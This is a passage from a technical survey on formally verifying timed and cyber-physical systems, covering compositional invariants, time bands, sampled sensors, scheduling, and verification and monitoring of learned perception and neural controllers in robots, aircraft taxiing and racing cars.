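*Compositional Invariant Generation for Timed Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Ben Rayana and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for verifying systems of timed automata by analysing each automaton separately and combining the results. The method computes which clock readings are possible in each state of each automaton, then adds facts about which combinations of states can occur. A solver checks whether these facts together imply the safety property. According to Bensalem, in *Compositional Verification of Timed Systems*, this analysis was too weak for even simple systems until the team added relations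 between the clocks of different automata.

One of his examples has a controller and two workers. The controller first waits at least 8 seconds. It then repeatedly resets its clock x, starts a worker when x reaches 4, and later sends that worker back to rest. A worker resets its own clock when it goes to rest, and can start again only when that clock shows at least 8. The system gets stuck if x reaches 4 and neither worker is ready. Ruling this out requires showing that whenever the controller is about to choose between two resting workers, at least one of their clocks is 4 or more ahead of x.

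When each module is analysed separately, the controller's clock x can be 0 at this point, and so can each resting worker's clock. Together, these results allow a state in which all three clocks are 0, from which the system would get stuck. The real system never reaches that state, but the separate analyses can't rule it out because none of them relates one module's clock to another's.

The remedy is to add a history clock for each action. The action resets its clock, and no guard tests the clock, so it does not affect the system's behaviour. When the controller and a worker act together, they reset their history clocks at the same moment, and the two readings stay equal until one of the actions occurs again. This equality is enough for a system with one worker. With two, the method also relies on the controller sending workers to rest at least 4 seconds apart. Once each worker has rested,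 the clock of the one that went to rest last equals x, so the other's clock is at least 4 seconds ahead of x. At the beginning, both workers' clocks are ahead because the controller's first wait is long.

Ben Rayana, Aștefănoaei and colleagues (2015) argue in *Compositional Verification for Timed Systems Based on Automatic Invariant Generation* that timed modules are hard to verify separately because time advances for all of them at once, which synchronises them continuously. Analysing one module alone loses that synchronisation. Dongol and Hayes's rules preserve it by evaluating both programs' predicates over the same interval, but people have to find and prove the guarantees.

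The automatic method can handle much larger systems. For a controller that cools a reactor with rods, Ben Rayana and colleagues proved the absence of deadlock with 300 rods in under six minutes, while Uppaal, a widely used model checker for timed automata, had no result for 10 rods after five hours. Uppaal can be faster on other systems. For a level crossing with 124 trains, Bensalem reports that Uppaal took 1.5 seconds and the new method almost 18. History clocks can also express timing requirements directly. For a pacemaker, Ben Rayana and colleagues used the difference between two history clocks to prove a minimum time between a sensed heartbeat and the next artificial one.

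The method proves only safety properties, and it can fail to prove a true one. When the solver finds a state that violates the property, the 2015 tool can't determine whether the system could reach that state.

In *Compositional Abstraction for Timed Systems with Broadcast Synchronization*, Chen, Zhang and Vaandrager (2025) instead replace some modules with simpler models and prove that any safety property of the simplified system also holds for the original. In their systems, one automaton can signal many others at once, but the receivers may not change shared variables in response. Without this restriction, two modules could set the same variable at the same moment, as in the tank with a hose and a pump. In one of their examples, the variable ends up as 2 or 1 depending on the order in which the modules are listed.

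## Inexact clocks, sampled sensors and late jobs (2010–2023)

The proof that the can-clearing robot meets its 46-second deadline fails if the robot reads its sensor only at intervals, because it may turn past a can between two readings.

Suppose the robot turns at 36 degrees per second and reads its sensor every 0.1 seconds, so that it turns 3.6 degrees between readings. A can 6 centimetres wide at a distance of 1 metre covers about 3.4 degrees. If the can lies entirely between the directions of two consecutive readings, the robot misses it. This happens for fewer than one in twenty of the can's possible positions. But a full turn takes exactly 100 readings, so if the timing is perfectly regular, the robot reads in the same 100 directions on every turn and keeps turning forever without detecting the can. Small irregularities in the timing would probably help it find the can eventually, but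 nobody could derive a deadline from them.

If the robot takes a reading every 0.05 seconds, it turns only 1.8 degrees between readings, so at least one reading falls on the can. But at the farthest point on the table, 2 metres away, the same can covers only 1.7 degrees, and the robot could miss it. If readings are at most 0.047 seconds apart, the robot finds any can on the table within one full turn, so the ten-second limit for the search still holds.

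### Time bands

Clocks, motors and pumps have similar inaccuracies, and a proof that treated them all on the finest time scale would soon become unreadable. In 2010 Alan Burns and Ian Hayes published a framework that divides a system's description into time bands. In *Deriving specifications of control programs for cyber physical systems* (2019), Burns, Hayes and Jones define a band by its granularity, which is its unit of time, and its precision, which is the longest that an event may last and still count as instantaneous. An event in one band can be an activity in a finer band, where it takes time and consists of other events.

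Their example is a sluice gate that lets water into a field for, say, two hours and then stays closed for ten.

| Band | Granularity | Precision | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1 hour | 3 minutes | the gate opens and closes on schedule |
| Minute | 1 minute | 3 seconds | the motor runs until the gate reaches the top or bottom |
| Second | 1 second | 10 milliseconds | the motor starts up and slows down |

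In the hour band, the gate is either open or closed, and opening it is an event. In the minute band, opening the gate is an activity in which the controller sets the direction to "up", starts the motor, waits for the sensor at the top, and stops the motor. Meanwhile, the gate is in a third position, between open and closed, which doesn't exist in the hour band. The proof that connects the two bands has to show that the activity leaves the gate open and takes no longer than the hour band's precision of three minutes. The motor needs at most one minute.

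Proofs about the schedule can then ignore the motor. A farmer who asks for two hours of water also accepts a few minutes either way, and nobody has to write this into the requirement. Earlier versions of the method put everything on a single time scale, which led to mistakes. Burns and colleagues recall a draft in which one formula covered both the share of time the gate should be open and the time needed to move it. The formula accidentally forced every later period to repeat the pattern of the first hour.

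Precision also limits how accurately a controller can measure a changing quantity. The sensor takes each reading at an unknown moment within the band's precision, so the true value may differ from the reading by as much as the quantity can change in that time. For example, if the robot's sensor has a precision of 0.05 seconds, a reading of the turning robot's direction is accurate to within 1.8 degrees.

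### Possibly true and definitely true

A controller that reads several sensors one after another can also observe a situation that never existed. For example, the left and right wheels of a cart may always turn at the same speed. If the cart accelerates after the controller reads 0.2 metres per second for the left wheel, the controller may then read 0.3 for the right wheel. According to these readings, the cart is turning left, although it is driving straight ahead.

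Dongol and Hayes (2011), in *Approximating Idealised Real-Time Specifications Using Time Bands*, call such a combination an apparent state. An apparent state of an interval gives each variable a value it had at some moment in the interval, and the moment can differ between variables. A condition is definitely true on an interval if it holds in every apparent state, and possibly true if it holds in at least one. "Both wheels turn at the same speed" is true of the cart at every moment, but it is not definitely true while the cart accelerates. "The cart is turning" is possibly true then, although it is never actually true. If only one variable in a condition changes during the interval, "definitely" means at every moment of the interval and "possibly" means at some moment.

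In a program with sampled sensors, an action may run as long as its guard is possibly true in each of a series of intervals no longer than the band's precision. Near a threshold, two opposite guards can both be possibly true, so the controller may choose either action and the proof must cover both.

Dongol and Hayes show how this changes a guard, using the example of a pump that removes water from a mine. To prevent an explosion, the pump must be at a standstill whenever the methane level is at or above a critical value. If the sensors were perfect and the pump stopped instantly, the controller's guard could use that critical value as its threshold. With sampling, the controller may continue pumping as long as each short interval contains some moment when the methane was below the threshold, and the level can rise after that moment.

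Suppose the critical level is 1.00 percent, methane rises by at most 0.01 percentage points per second, and the precision of the sampling is 2 seconds. While the controller is pumping, the level can exceed the threshold by up to 0.02 percentage points, so the threshold must be no higher than 0.98 percent. If the pump also takes up to 3 seconds to stop, 5 seconds can pass between the last moment the methane is below the threshold and the moment the pump stops, so the threshold must be below 0.95 percent.

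The published proof uses symbols instead of these numbers. It proves the safety property separately for each line of the program, assuming only that the line's guard was possibly true. The rule for this closely resembles the one for perfect sensors. The rely condition must again split and the safety property must join, so that results for short intervals carry over to long ones. The pump must also be at a standstill when the program starts. In 2012, Dongol and Hayes added rely/guarantee rules for programs whose components belong to different time bands, and used them to prove properties of the same pump.

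### Progress with sampled sensors

The pump stays safe if it stops too early, so a lower threshold is enough to repair the safety proof. In a progress proof, an error in either direction is a problem, because a robot that stops turning too early or too late fails to reach its can.

Dongol and colleagues left open the problem of proving progress under sampling in 2014. A sampled controller may not react until the robot has turned past the can, and the robot then drives forward with nothing ahead of it until the next reading. A proof would have to show that such mistakes don't accumulate, for instance that the robot doesn't switch between two actions forever.

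Clark, Dongol and Robinson (2019), in *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs*, return to progress with a robot that collects bottles. It acts on a store of beliefs, which it updates with each new batch of sensor readings. They prove one step of its task, that if the robot sees no bottle, turning will eventually make it see one. The proof rests mainly on three assumptions:

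- When the program orders a turn, the robot turns at the speed ordered.
- A robot that keeps turning eventually has a bottle in front of it.
- A robot with a bottle in front of it sees a bottle.

If the robot never saw a bottle, it would keep turning, so a bottle would eventually be in front of it and it would see the bottle after all.

This doesn't solve the sampling problem. In the model, a run is a sequence of steps with a sensor reading at each, so "in front" means in front at the moment of a reading. A robot that takes readings every 0.1 seconds can violate the assumption about turning, because a narrow bottle may be in front of it only between readings. The proof also gives no deadline, since its logic describes the order of events but not their times. But it keeps assumptions about actions, physics and sensors separate, so an engineer could try to derive the one about turning from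 the robot's speed, its sampling interval and the width of a bottle, as in the calculation for the can, without changing the rest of the proof.

### Smaller guarantees for weaker assumptions

Safety margins cover small errors but not a broken sensor. Under an ordinary rely/guarantee specification, a module no longer has to guarantee anything once its rely condition fails. Burns and colleagues therefore propose nested conditions, where the module must provide the full guarantee under a strong rely condition and a reduced guarantee if only a weaker one holds. The module must satisfy every layer of the specification.

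For the sluice gate, the strong rely condition has three parts. A running motor opens the gate within two minutes, the gate doesn't move while the motor is stopped, and the top sensor is on exactly when the gate is open. If all three hold, the controller is guaranteed to open the gate in time. But if the top sensor breaks, the controller waits for a signal that never comes, and the motor may burn out. The controller can't distinguish a failed sensor from a failed motor or a stuck gate.

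The second layer has the rely condition "true", which holds whatever breaks. It guarantees only that the controller never runs the motor for more than three minutes in any thirty. Since a working gate opens within a minute, this limit doesn't interfere with the full guarantee. When the controller cuts the power, the gate may be in any position, so its state in the hour band becomes "undefined". A special failure event, which could trigger a warning horn, then replaces the event of opening the gate.

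The controller doesn't need to find out which rely condition holds, because a time limit on the motor works in either case. In general, Burns and colleagues don't expect programs to check their own assumptions. They repeat the software engineer Michael Jackson's argument about preconditions. A program that checks its precondition consists of a check and a main part. The main part still has the same precondition, so by the same reasoning it should contain a check too, and so on without end. If a client wants the controller to report failures, the specification has to include that requirement.

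A fault report also has to allow for sampling. The gate's top and bottom sensors should never be on together, but a controller can't read both at exactly the same moment. The specification therefore allows the controller to report a fault if both sensors are on within an interval shorter than the band's precision, and requires it to report one if the interval is longer.

The can-clearing robot already has two such layers, because its safety property depends only on correct sensors, while its delivery deadline depends on the whole rely condition.

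Burns and colleagues call their notation illustrative and leave its full formal definition to later work. Their derivation of the gate's controller is therefore a careful design argument that somebody could turn into a formal proof.

### Jobs that take longer than expected

A controller can read its sensor every 0.05 seconds only if its processor has time. The processor usually has other work, and a program called a scheduler decides which job runs next. Each job has a deadline and an estimate of the most processor time it will need. The scheduler depends on the jobs staying within their estimates, and the jobs depend on the scheduler giving them that time before their deadlines.

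*A Rely-Guarantee Specification of Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (Jones and Burns, 2021) treats the passage of time as a process that runs in parallel with the scheduler and the jobs, and that no program can influence. This process guarantees that the computer's clock agrees with real time to within the band's precision, and that a job's recorded running time increases only while the job is running.

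In a later version, Jones and Burns express progress as the invariant that no unfinished job is past its deadline. The clock advances whatever the scheduler does, so the scheduler can preserve this invariant only by getting jobs finished. A guarantee condition would be too weak because it restricts only the steps the scheduler takes, so an idle scheduler would satisfy it.

The later version specifies a scheduler that always runs the job with the earliest deadline. Other researchers have used a proof assistant to prove that this policy meets all deadlines if any schedule can. Jones and Burns argue that every job then finishes by its deadline, to within the scheduler's precision of perhaps 100 microseconds. This holds if the jobs stay within their estimates and arrive no faster than the planners assumed when they checked that the processor could handle the load.

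Some jobs will run longer than estimated, so designers divide jobs by criticality. On a robot, reading the sensor might have high criticality and writing a log low criticality. A high-criticality job has two time estimates, a normal one and a longer, more cautious one.

In the example from 2021, a high-criticality job has run for 10 units of time. The normal estimate of its total running time is 15 units, the cautious estimate is 18, and its deadline is at time 56. The job can therefore wait until time 51 if the normal estimate is right, but only until 48 if it needs the full 18 units. If it is still waiting at time 50 and needs all 8 remaining units, it finishes at 58 at the earliest, even if the scheduler drops everything else. The scheduler must therefore reserve time before anyone knows whether the job will need it. Jones and Burns make this point with time 52, which doesn't quite work,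 because by then even the normal 5 remaining units no longer fit.

In the later version, the reserve comes from a "virtual" deadline, which is earlier than the real one. High-criticality jobs have virtual deadlines during normal operation, so the scheduler tends to run them sooner. When one of them exceeds its normal estimate, the scheduler changes to a fault-tolerant mode. The high-criticality jobs then get their real deadlines, and the scheduler may ignore all the others. The guarantees depend on which assumption fails:

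| What happens | What the scheduler still guarantees |
|---|---|
| All jobs stay within their normal estimates | All jobs meet their deadlines |
| A low-criticality job exceeds its estimate, and the scheduler drops it | Jobs that stay within their estimates meet their deadlines |
| A high-criticality job exceeds its normal estimate but not its cautious one | High-criticality jobs meet their real deadlines |
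| A high-criticality job exceeds its cautious estimate, or jobs arrive faster than planned | Nothing |

Jones and Burns suggest that further layers could handle unexpected arrivals in a similar way. They also specify that the system can safely return to normal operation when no jobs are left.

The guarantees for both modes are supported by short arguments, not full proofs, and these arguments depend on the planners' calculations. Such calculations can be wrong. Jones and Burns quote a 2016 paper about an "alarming number of errata" in published analyses of this kind. The planners also need reliable estimates of how long each job takes, which must come from measurements or a model of the processor.

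## Learned perception and the assumptions it must meet (2017–2026)

Dongol and colleagues proved the can-clearing robot correct from its written program and didn't consider trained parts. We can infer from their proof where training would undermine it, but they didn't show this themselves.

A learned sensor undermines the rely condition that the sensors are always right, because the guards depend on what a network reports, which may differ from what is on the table. A single wrong report can cause a violation of the safety property. Suppose the robot is carrying a can to the depot, and the network reports a can ahead that the robot is neither holding nor touching. The first guard that holds is then the one for *ungrasp*, so the robot drops the can.

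Using a learned skill, such as a trained policy for grasping, still requires a proof that the action succeeds within its time limit and that the robot doesn't lose contact with the can meanwhile. Dongol and colleagues argue from a formula for how fast the grippers close, but nobody has such a formula for a trained policy.

A learned planner replaces the ordered list itself. The progression theorem applies to the list line by line and requires each action to lead to a guard higher up. If a planner picks every action afresh, there is no fixed order to work through, and the robot might switch between turning and driving forever, even if each action works by itself.

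Perception affects all three cases, because trained skills and planners also act on what the sensors report.

### Why nobody can write down "there is a can"

A contract for the learned sensor would have to require the network to report "can ahead" for every image that shows a can ahead. The report is easy to formalise because it is one of a few labels, but the set of images is not easy to formalise. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that all such arrays of numbers are technically images, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones.

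Describing the object in words leaves the same problem for its parts. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all connected. Checking an image against this description would require definitions of "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which don't exist either. The paper calls this the grounding problem. According to *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), specifying the inputs by hand is no easier than programming the whole task directly.

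Researchers therefore use substitutes. The most common is robustness, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define for a network f around a known input x̂:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, for every x

This property requires that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Stating it requires only a labelled photograph, not a definition of a can. But it doesn't cover images far from the labelled ones, and a photograph of the same can from a new angle may differ in almost every pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in operation. Since that set usually has no precise definition either, people approximate it with small regions around the training images.

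Another substitute is a second network. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains one to recognise stop signs and uses its output in the specification of the network that drives the car. A proof then shows that the two networks agree, so the car can satisfy the property without stopping if both miss a snow-covered sign. *CAMUS* uses a simulator to define objects, so a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. Contracts in *ScenicProver* can similarly refer to the positions of objects in a simulated scene. Both approaches avoid having to describe objects in terms of pixels, but they leave open how closely the simulated scenes resemble real ones.

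The problem does not arise when the inputs have a clear meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses networks whose inputs are the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. Its engineers could write requirements directly in those terms, for example that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) was an early attempt to use such results in a compositional proof. In its example, a car must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle requires the car to stop within 3 seconds of the network outputting "red". The network's contract is a set of regions, each around a cluster of labelled inputs, and a solver has proved that all inputs within a region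 get the same label. For ACAS Xu, the solver confirmed 177 regions, but for 52 of them it ruled out only particular wrong labels.

This proof has two gaps. First, it does not cover images of red lights that lie outside all the regions, as Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge. They propose a runtime monitor, a program that detects such inputs during operation and triggers a fail-safe action. Second, the deadlines leave no time for perception. If the camera and the network need 0.2 seconds, the brakes must stop the car within 2.8 seconds instead of 3.

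### Starting from the controller

Five years later, Păsăreanu, Mangal and other colleagues (2023) reversed the question in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, asking which sequences of perception reports keep the machine safe, whatever the images look like. Because the reports come from a short list, the answer needs no formula over pixels.

The answer is a weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on a component under which the rest of the system satisfies its property. Let M be the controller together with the machine's movements, and P the safety property. An assumption A is weakest if, for every possible combination N of camera and network, M ∥ N satisfies P exactly when N satisfies A. The computation has five steps:

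1. Model M with finitely many states, and check that it is safe when every report is correct. Any error at this stage lies in the controller or the model of the machine.
2. Allow the network to report anything at any time, and mark every violation of P as an error.
3. Work backwards from the errors, and mark every state from which the machine can reach one before the next report, since no report could then prevent it.
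4. Group the states that an observer can't tell apart. If a group contains an error, the whole group counts as an error.
5. Delete the errors. The sequences of reports that remain form the assumption.

In this example, a robot drives along a tabletop divided into three lanes. A network reports the robot's lane, and the controller steers one lane towards the middle. The table shows where the robot ends up after each report.

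| True lane | Report "left": one lane to the right | Report "middle": straight on | Report "right": one lane to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | middle | left | falls off |
| middle | right | middle | left |
| right | falls off | right | middle |

With correct reports, the robot moves to the middle lane and stays there. With arbitrary reports, it can fall off if the network reports "right" in the left lane or "left" in the right lane. The weakest assumption that guarantees safety is that the network never makes either error. The network may report anything in the middle lane, and it can confuse the left lane with the middle one without making the robot fall off.

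Păsăreanu and colleagues call these conditions local specifications. Testers can check them on single photographs if they know which lane each was taken in.

A monitor on the robot receives the reports but not the true lane. If the robot starts in the middle lane, the monitor can compute each later lane from the reports. After one report of "left", the robot is in the right lane, so a second "left" would make it fall. The monitor needs three states, one for each lane, and has to intervene when the second "left" arrives.

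If the starting lane is unknown, all three lanes form one group. A report of "left" might push the robot off the right side, and "right" might push it off the left, so the monitor can allow only "middle". The monitor would stop even a perfect network that correctly reported the left lane. The same happens gradually if the wheels sometimes slip and the robot stays in its lane. After a "left" followed by a "right", the robot could be in any lane, and from then on only "middle" is safe.

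### An aircraft on a taxiway

The case study in the 2023 paper is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. Boeing supplied two safety properties: the aircraft is never more than 8 metres from the line and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

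Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into parallel strips and the headings into left, straight and right. Their model checker found no errors under perfect perception. They then computed the assumption on the network's reports for increasingly narrow strips, using a laptop:

| Strips | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
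| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The small assumptions make efficient monitors. The 101 strips and three headings give 303 combinations, but two can't occur. In the model, an aircraft heading right has just moved right, so it is never in the leftmost strip, and an aircraft heading left is likewise never in the rightmost. The assumption has 301 states, one for each combination the aircraft can reach. This size shows that the monitor works as in the three-lane example, by calculating the aircraft's position from a known start and the commands since then.

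This works because movements in the model are exact. The guarantee doesn't cover a real aircraft drifting in a crosswind. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an aircraft that starts on the line stays safe if the network always reports "centre, straight". A network might also report this with the lens covered. The real aircraft would then slowly leave the taxiway, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

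The local specifications depend less on this, because they refer to the true position. For an aircraft in the right-hand strip that is heading right, the three of nine possible reports that make the controller turn left are acceptable. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that their industry partner uses such specifications to work out requirements for the network. They also suggest training networks to meet these looser specifications, but leave that to future work.

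The error rates in the paper's appendix, which come from running a network on photographs, show that even the weakest assumption is hard to meet. In the situation just described, the network gives an unacceptable report about 26 percent of the time. Multiplying the rates through the model for runs that start on the centre line shows that the monitor stops about 8 percent of runs by the second report and nearly half by the tenth. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

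### After the alarm

When the network violates the assumption, the model enters an abort state that it never leaves. The modelled aircraft is then safe because it no longer moves, but a real one would still be rolling. If it were travelling at 10 metres per second, heading 20 degrees to the right and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need 20 metres to stop and would move almost 7 metres sideways. If the taxiway is divided into three strips, each is just over 5 metres wide, so an aircraft that had just entered the right-hand strip would still leave the taxiway.

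A weakest assumption makes this problem worse, because it permits every report until the next command would cause a violation. The fallback needs its own contract guaranteeing a safe stop from every state in which the alarm can sound. The monitor must then enforce a stronger assumption that leaves room to stop. Another option is to replace the dangerous command, as filters on a learned policy's actions do.

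A companion paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), makes the fallback more gradual. The system checks inside the network for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If the check fails, the system takes another photograph, and it aborts only after several failures in a row. In the paper's data, 82 percent of the photographs passed, and heading accuracy rose from 70 percent on all photographs to 76 percent on those that passed. The model treats the photographs as independent, which gives three failures in a row a probability of about 0.6 percent, but a low sun would affect successive photographs in the same way. The model also has the aircraft stand still while the system takes another photograph.

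A network's confidence does not reliably reveal its errors. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that networks can be wrong with high confidence and that traditional safety monitors often assume the perceived state is correct.

No alarm of this kind restores progress. An aircraft that has aborted satisfies both safety properties but never reaches the runway. Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the assumption from safety properties alone, so a network can satisfy it and still prevent the aircraft from making useful progress.

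The can-clearing robot shows why monitoring progress is harder. If its learned sensor never reports a can, the robot turns forever, even though no single report is dangerous. A monitor could raise an alarm when the sensor reports no can for ten seconds, the time a full turn takes. But it would also raise one at an empty table, because the robot can detect cans only with that sensor. After an alarm, the robot could offer a reduced guarantee, as with the nested conditions for the sluice gate, and stop and call for help. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) requires a good monitor to make the system safer without making it less available.

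### Changing light and broken contracts

By 2025, some of the same researchers had moved from strict guarantees to probabilities. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, observe that once a network violates its contract, the contract can't be used to determine how safe the system is. They return to TaxiNet and replace the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. The companion paper had done this with a single table, which assumes that the mix of images never changes. But TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright photographs and only 54 percent of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues use a separate table for each lighting condition.

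They then prove a bound for each stretch of operation, called a scenario, and combine the bounds with a rule much like Hoare's for two consecutive lines of a program. Suppose one scenario ends in an error with probability at most ε, and otherwise leaves the aircraft in the condition that the next one requires. If the next has an error probability of at most ε', the two together have at most

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε').

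For an aircraft that very probably starts on the line and facing straight, the worst-case error probability over two scenarios of 20 steps is 3 percent in bright light and 55 percent in the dark. Pooling all the photographs gives 31 percent, which is far from the figure for either condition. A bound of 1 percent for each scenario grows to 63 percent over a hundred scenarios.

The method can also include a deadline in the safety property. In a second case study, a simulated model car has 30 steps to complete each section of a race track, and missing this limit counts as an error. The worst-case error probability was 34 percent for four left turns, 7 percent for four right turns and zero for four straight sections. Watson and colleagues advise readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

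Other researchers keep strict contracts but restrict where they apply. A perception contract assigns to each true state a set of outputs that should contain the network's output in that state, at least in some environments. The proof then uses these sets in place of the network. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) construct such contracts from data for a landing aircraft and for a drone that flies through gates. Their method also identifies conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract during operation to find the states that could have produced the network's output, and then corrects that output.

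Some recent monitors are designed to work without a list of labels. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies temporal logic to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent an image. One of its example properties, that a gripper must not drop an object before reaching a deposit box, is almost the same as the can-clearing owner's demand. But the monitor still has the grounding problem, because it relies on a learned representation to determine whether the gripper is "holding" something.

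*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, reaches the related conclusion that contracts at interfaces are insufficient if a report's meaning changes from one module to the next. For example, a new network might report "can ahead" for a can anywhere in the picture, while the drive module responds as if the can were directly in front.

### Steps and seconds

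The TaxiNet papers count time in steps but never give the length of a step in seconds. Watson and colleagues don't give it either for the model car's limit of 30 steps.

The length of a step in the model depends on the width of the strips, because an aircraft that turns away from straight, or keeps heading left or right, moves by exactly one strip per step. At 10 metres per second and 20 degrees to the line, an aircraft moves sideways at about 3.4 metres per second. Crossing one strip takes about 1.6 seconds if the taxiway is divided into three, but less than 0.05 seconds if it is divided into 101. Ten such steps last about 16 seconds with the wide strips and half a second with the narrow ones. The camera, network and controller must all run within each step, which may be impossible with the narrow strips.

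No fixed step length is exactly right, because the crossing time depends on the angle and on where in the strip the aircraft starts. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that dividing positions into cells can introduce inaccuracies, and plan to extend their method to continuous states. A more faithful discrete model would let the aircraft cross no strip, one strip or several in a step. A monitor that receives only the reports could then no longer track the aircraft's position, as happens for the robot with slipping wheels, and would have to forbid many harmless reports.

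## Learned controllers with a proof for each skill (2019–2026)

It is easier to write requirements for a trained network that steers a car than for one that looks for cans in images, because the requirements concern positions and speeds. Engineers can often write equations for how the machine moves, too. From about 2019, researchers built tools that use these equations to calculate what a machine can do when a given network controls it. The calculations work only for short periods of operation, so a longer task needs a proof for each skill and a way to combine the proofs.

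### Every place the car could be

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, such as all positions within 10 centimetres of the middle of a lane. It calculates which commands the network can give in those states, then which states the car can be in one step later, and repeats this for each following step. If none of these sets touches a wall, a car that starts in the first set cannot crash during the time the analysis covers.

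The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the tools replace them with simpler, slightly larger ones. The proof stays sound because the larger set still contains every state the car can reach. But each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess builds up.

Suppose a controller corrects half of the car's distance from the middle at every step. A car that starts within 10 centimetres of the middle is then within 5 centimetres after one step and within 0.01 after ten. A crude analysis might track only that the position lies between −10 and 10 and the correction between −5 and 5, and not that the correction always points towards the middle. It must then include the case where a car at 10 moves another 5 outwards, so the computed set of possible positions grows by half at each step and extends almost 6 metres on either side after ten.

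Practical tools track much of this dependence, so their sets grow more slowly. But if the run is long enough, the calculated set may touch a wall that the car would never hit, and the proof fails. Engineers usually deal with this by splitting the starting set into small pieces and analysing each separately. This takes a lot of computation when several quantities are uncertain. Splitting each of four quantities into 20 intervals, for example, gives 160,000 pieces.

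### One network for each kind of turn

In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues kept the calculations short by dividing the task into modes, each with its own network. Their case study is a simulated F1/10 racing car that drives between walls at up to 2.4 metres per second. The car measures its distance from the walls by laser (LiDAR), and its controller chooses a steering angle ten times a second. The tracks are made of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees.

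Ivanov and colleagues covered the five modes with two steering networks. They trained one for each kind of right turn by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They mirrored the inputs and outputs for left turns and used the 90-degree network on straight stretches. Other networks, together called the mode predictor, use the LiDAR readings to select the steering network.

As in Hoare's logic, each mode has a precondition and a postcondition, which here are regions of states near the start and end of the segment. The proof requires two checks:

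- From every state in a segment's starting region, the car reaches the end region without touching a wall.
- Every state in an end region lies in the starting region of the next segment, whichever kind that is.

A car that begins in a starting region therefore never crashes and keeps completing segments, however long the track is. There are almost ten million possible sequences of ten segments, and the same checks cover all of them.

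An algorithm proposes the regions from simulated runs. It notes which starting states led to crashes and where the other runs ended, then looks for the smallest boxes that fit these observations. If the boxes are wrong, the later proof fails. In the starting region it found, the car is 75 to 83 centimetres from the left wall of a track 1.5 metres wide, and at most 24 centimetres into the segment. The car points within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead and travels at exactly 2.4 metres per second. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the regions slightly for the proofs, to leave room for overestimates. They had to repeat the procedure three or four times with different rewards before a controller passed.

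The work required for the proof depended heavily on the controller's assumed reaction time. The car travels 24 centimetres between two readings, so it may be up to that far into a new segment before the controller can react. If the controller is assumed to react instantly, cutting the car's sideways position into 20 intervals is enough. Allowing for the delay makes the position along the track uncertain too, which raises the number of pieces to 1,000.

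| Turn | Hours per piece, instant reaction (20 pieces) | Hours per piece, ten readings a second (1,000 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 2.18 | 5.80 |
| 90° left | 2.38 | 7.08 |
| 120° right | 2.97 | 12.22 |
| 120° left | 2.87 | 11.41 |

The four turns together took about 208 hours of computation with instant reactions and 36,500 hours with realistic ones. The longer computation would take about 19 days on the 80-core machine that Ivanov and colleagues used, if each core handles one piece at a time.

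The networks accounted for only about 5 percent of this time. The laser rays were a bigger difficulty, because a ray near a corner can hit either of two walls and the analysis has to follow both cases. Some pieces split into more than 70 cases and took over 60 hours. The effort grows exponentially with the number of rays, so the study used 21, whereas the car's real sensor has 1,081.

Dividing the task also helped with training. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train networks of several sizes to each handle a whole track, but none completed a lap. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked.

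The proofs are less modular than the division into modes suggests. The mode predictor can be wrong, for instance when a sharp turn is still too far away for the LiDAR to distinguish it from a straight stretch. The proof for each segment therefore has to cover the predictor and every steering network it might choose. If engineers retrain the network for sharp turns, they may have to repeat the proof for straight stretches too.

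The theorem gives no deadline because the first check requires only that the car eventually reach the end region. But the calculation for each turn covers a finite time, so it could also give a latest arrival time. Adding these times would give a deadline for a track of known segments, much as the progression theorem adds the time limits of a robot's actions.

All of this concerns a simulated car with exact equations of motion and noiseless sensors. The proof also doesn't cover a car that starts from rest, because the starting region requires full speed.

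### A function that runs down to zero

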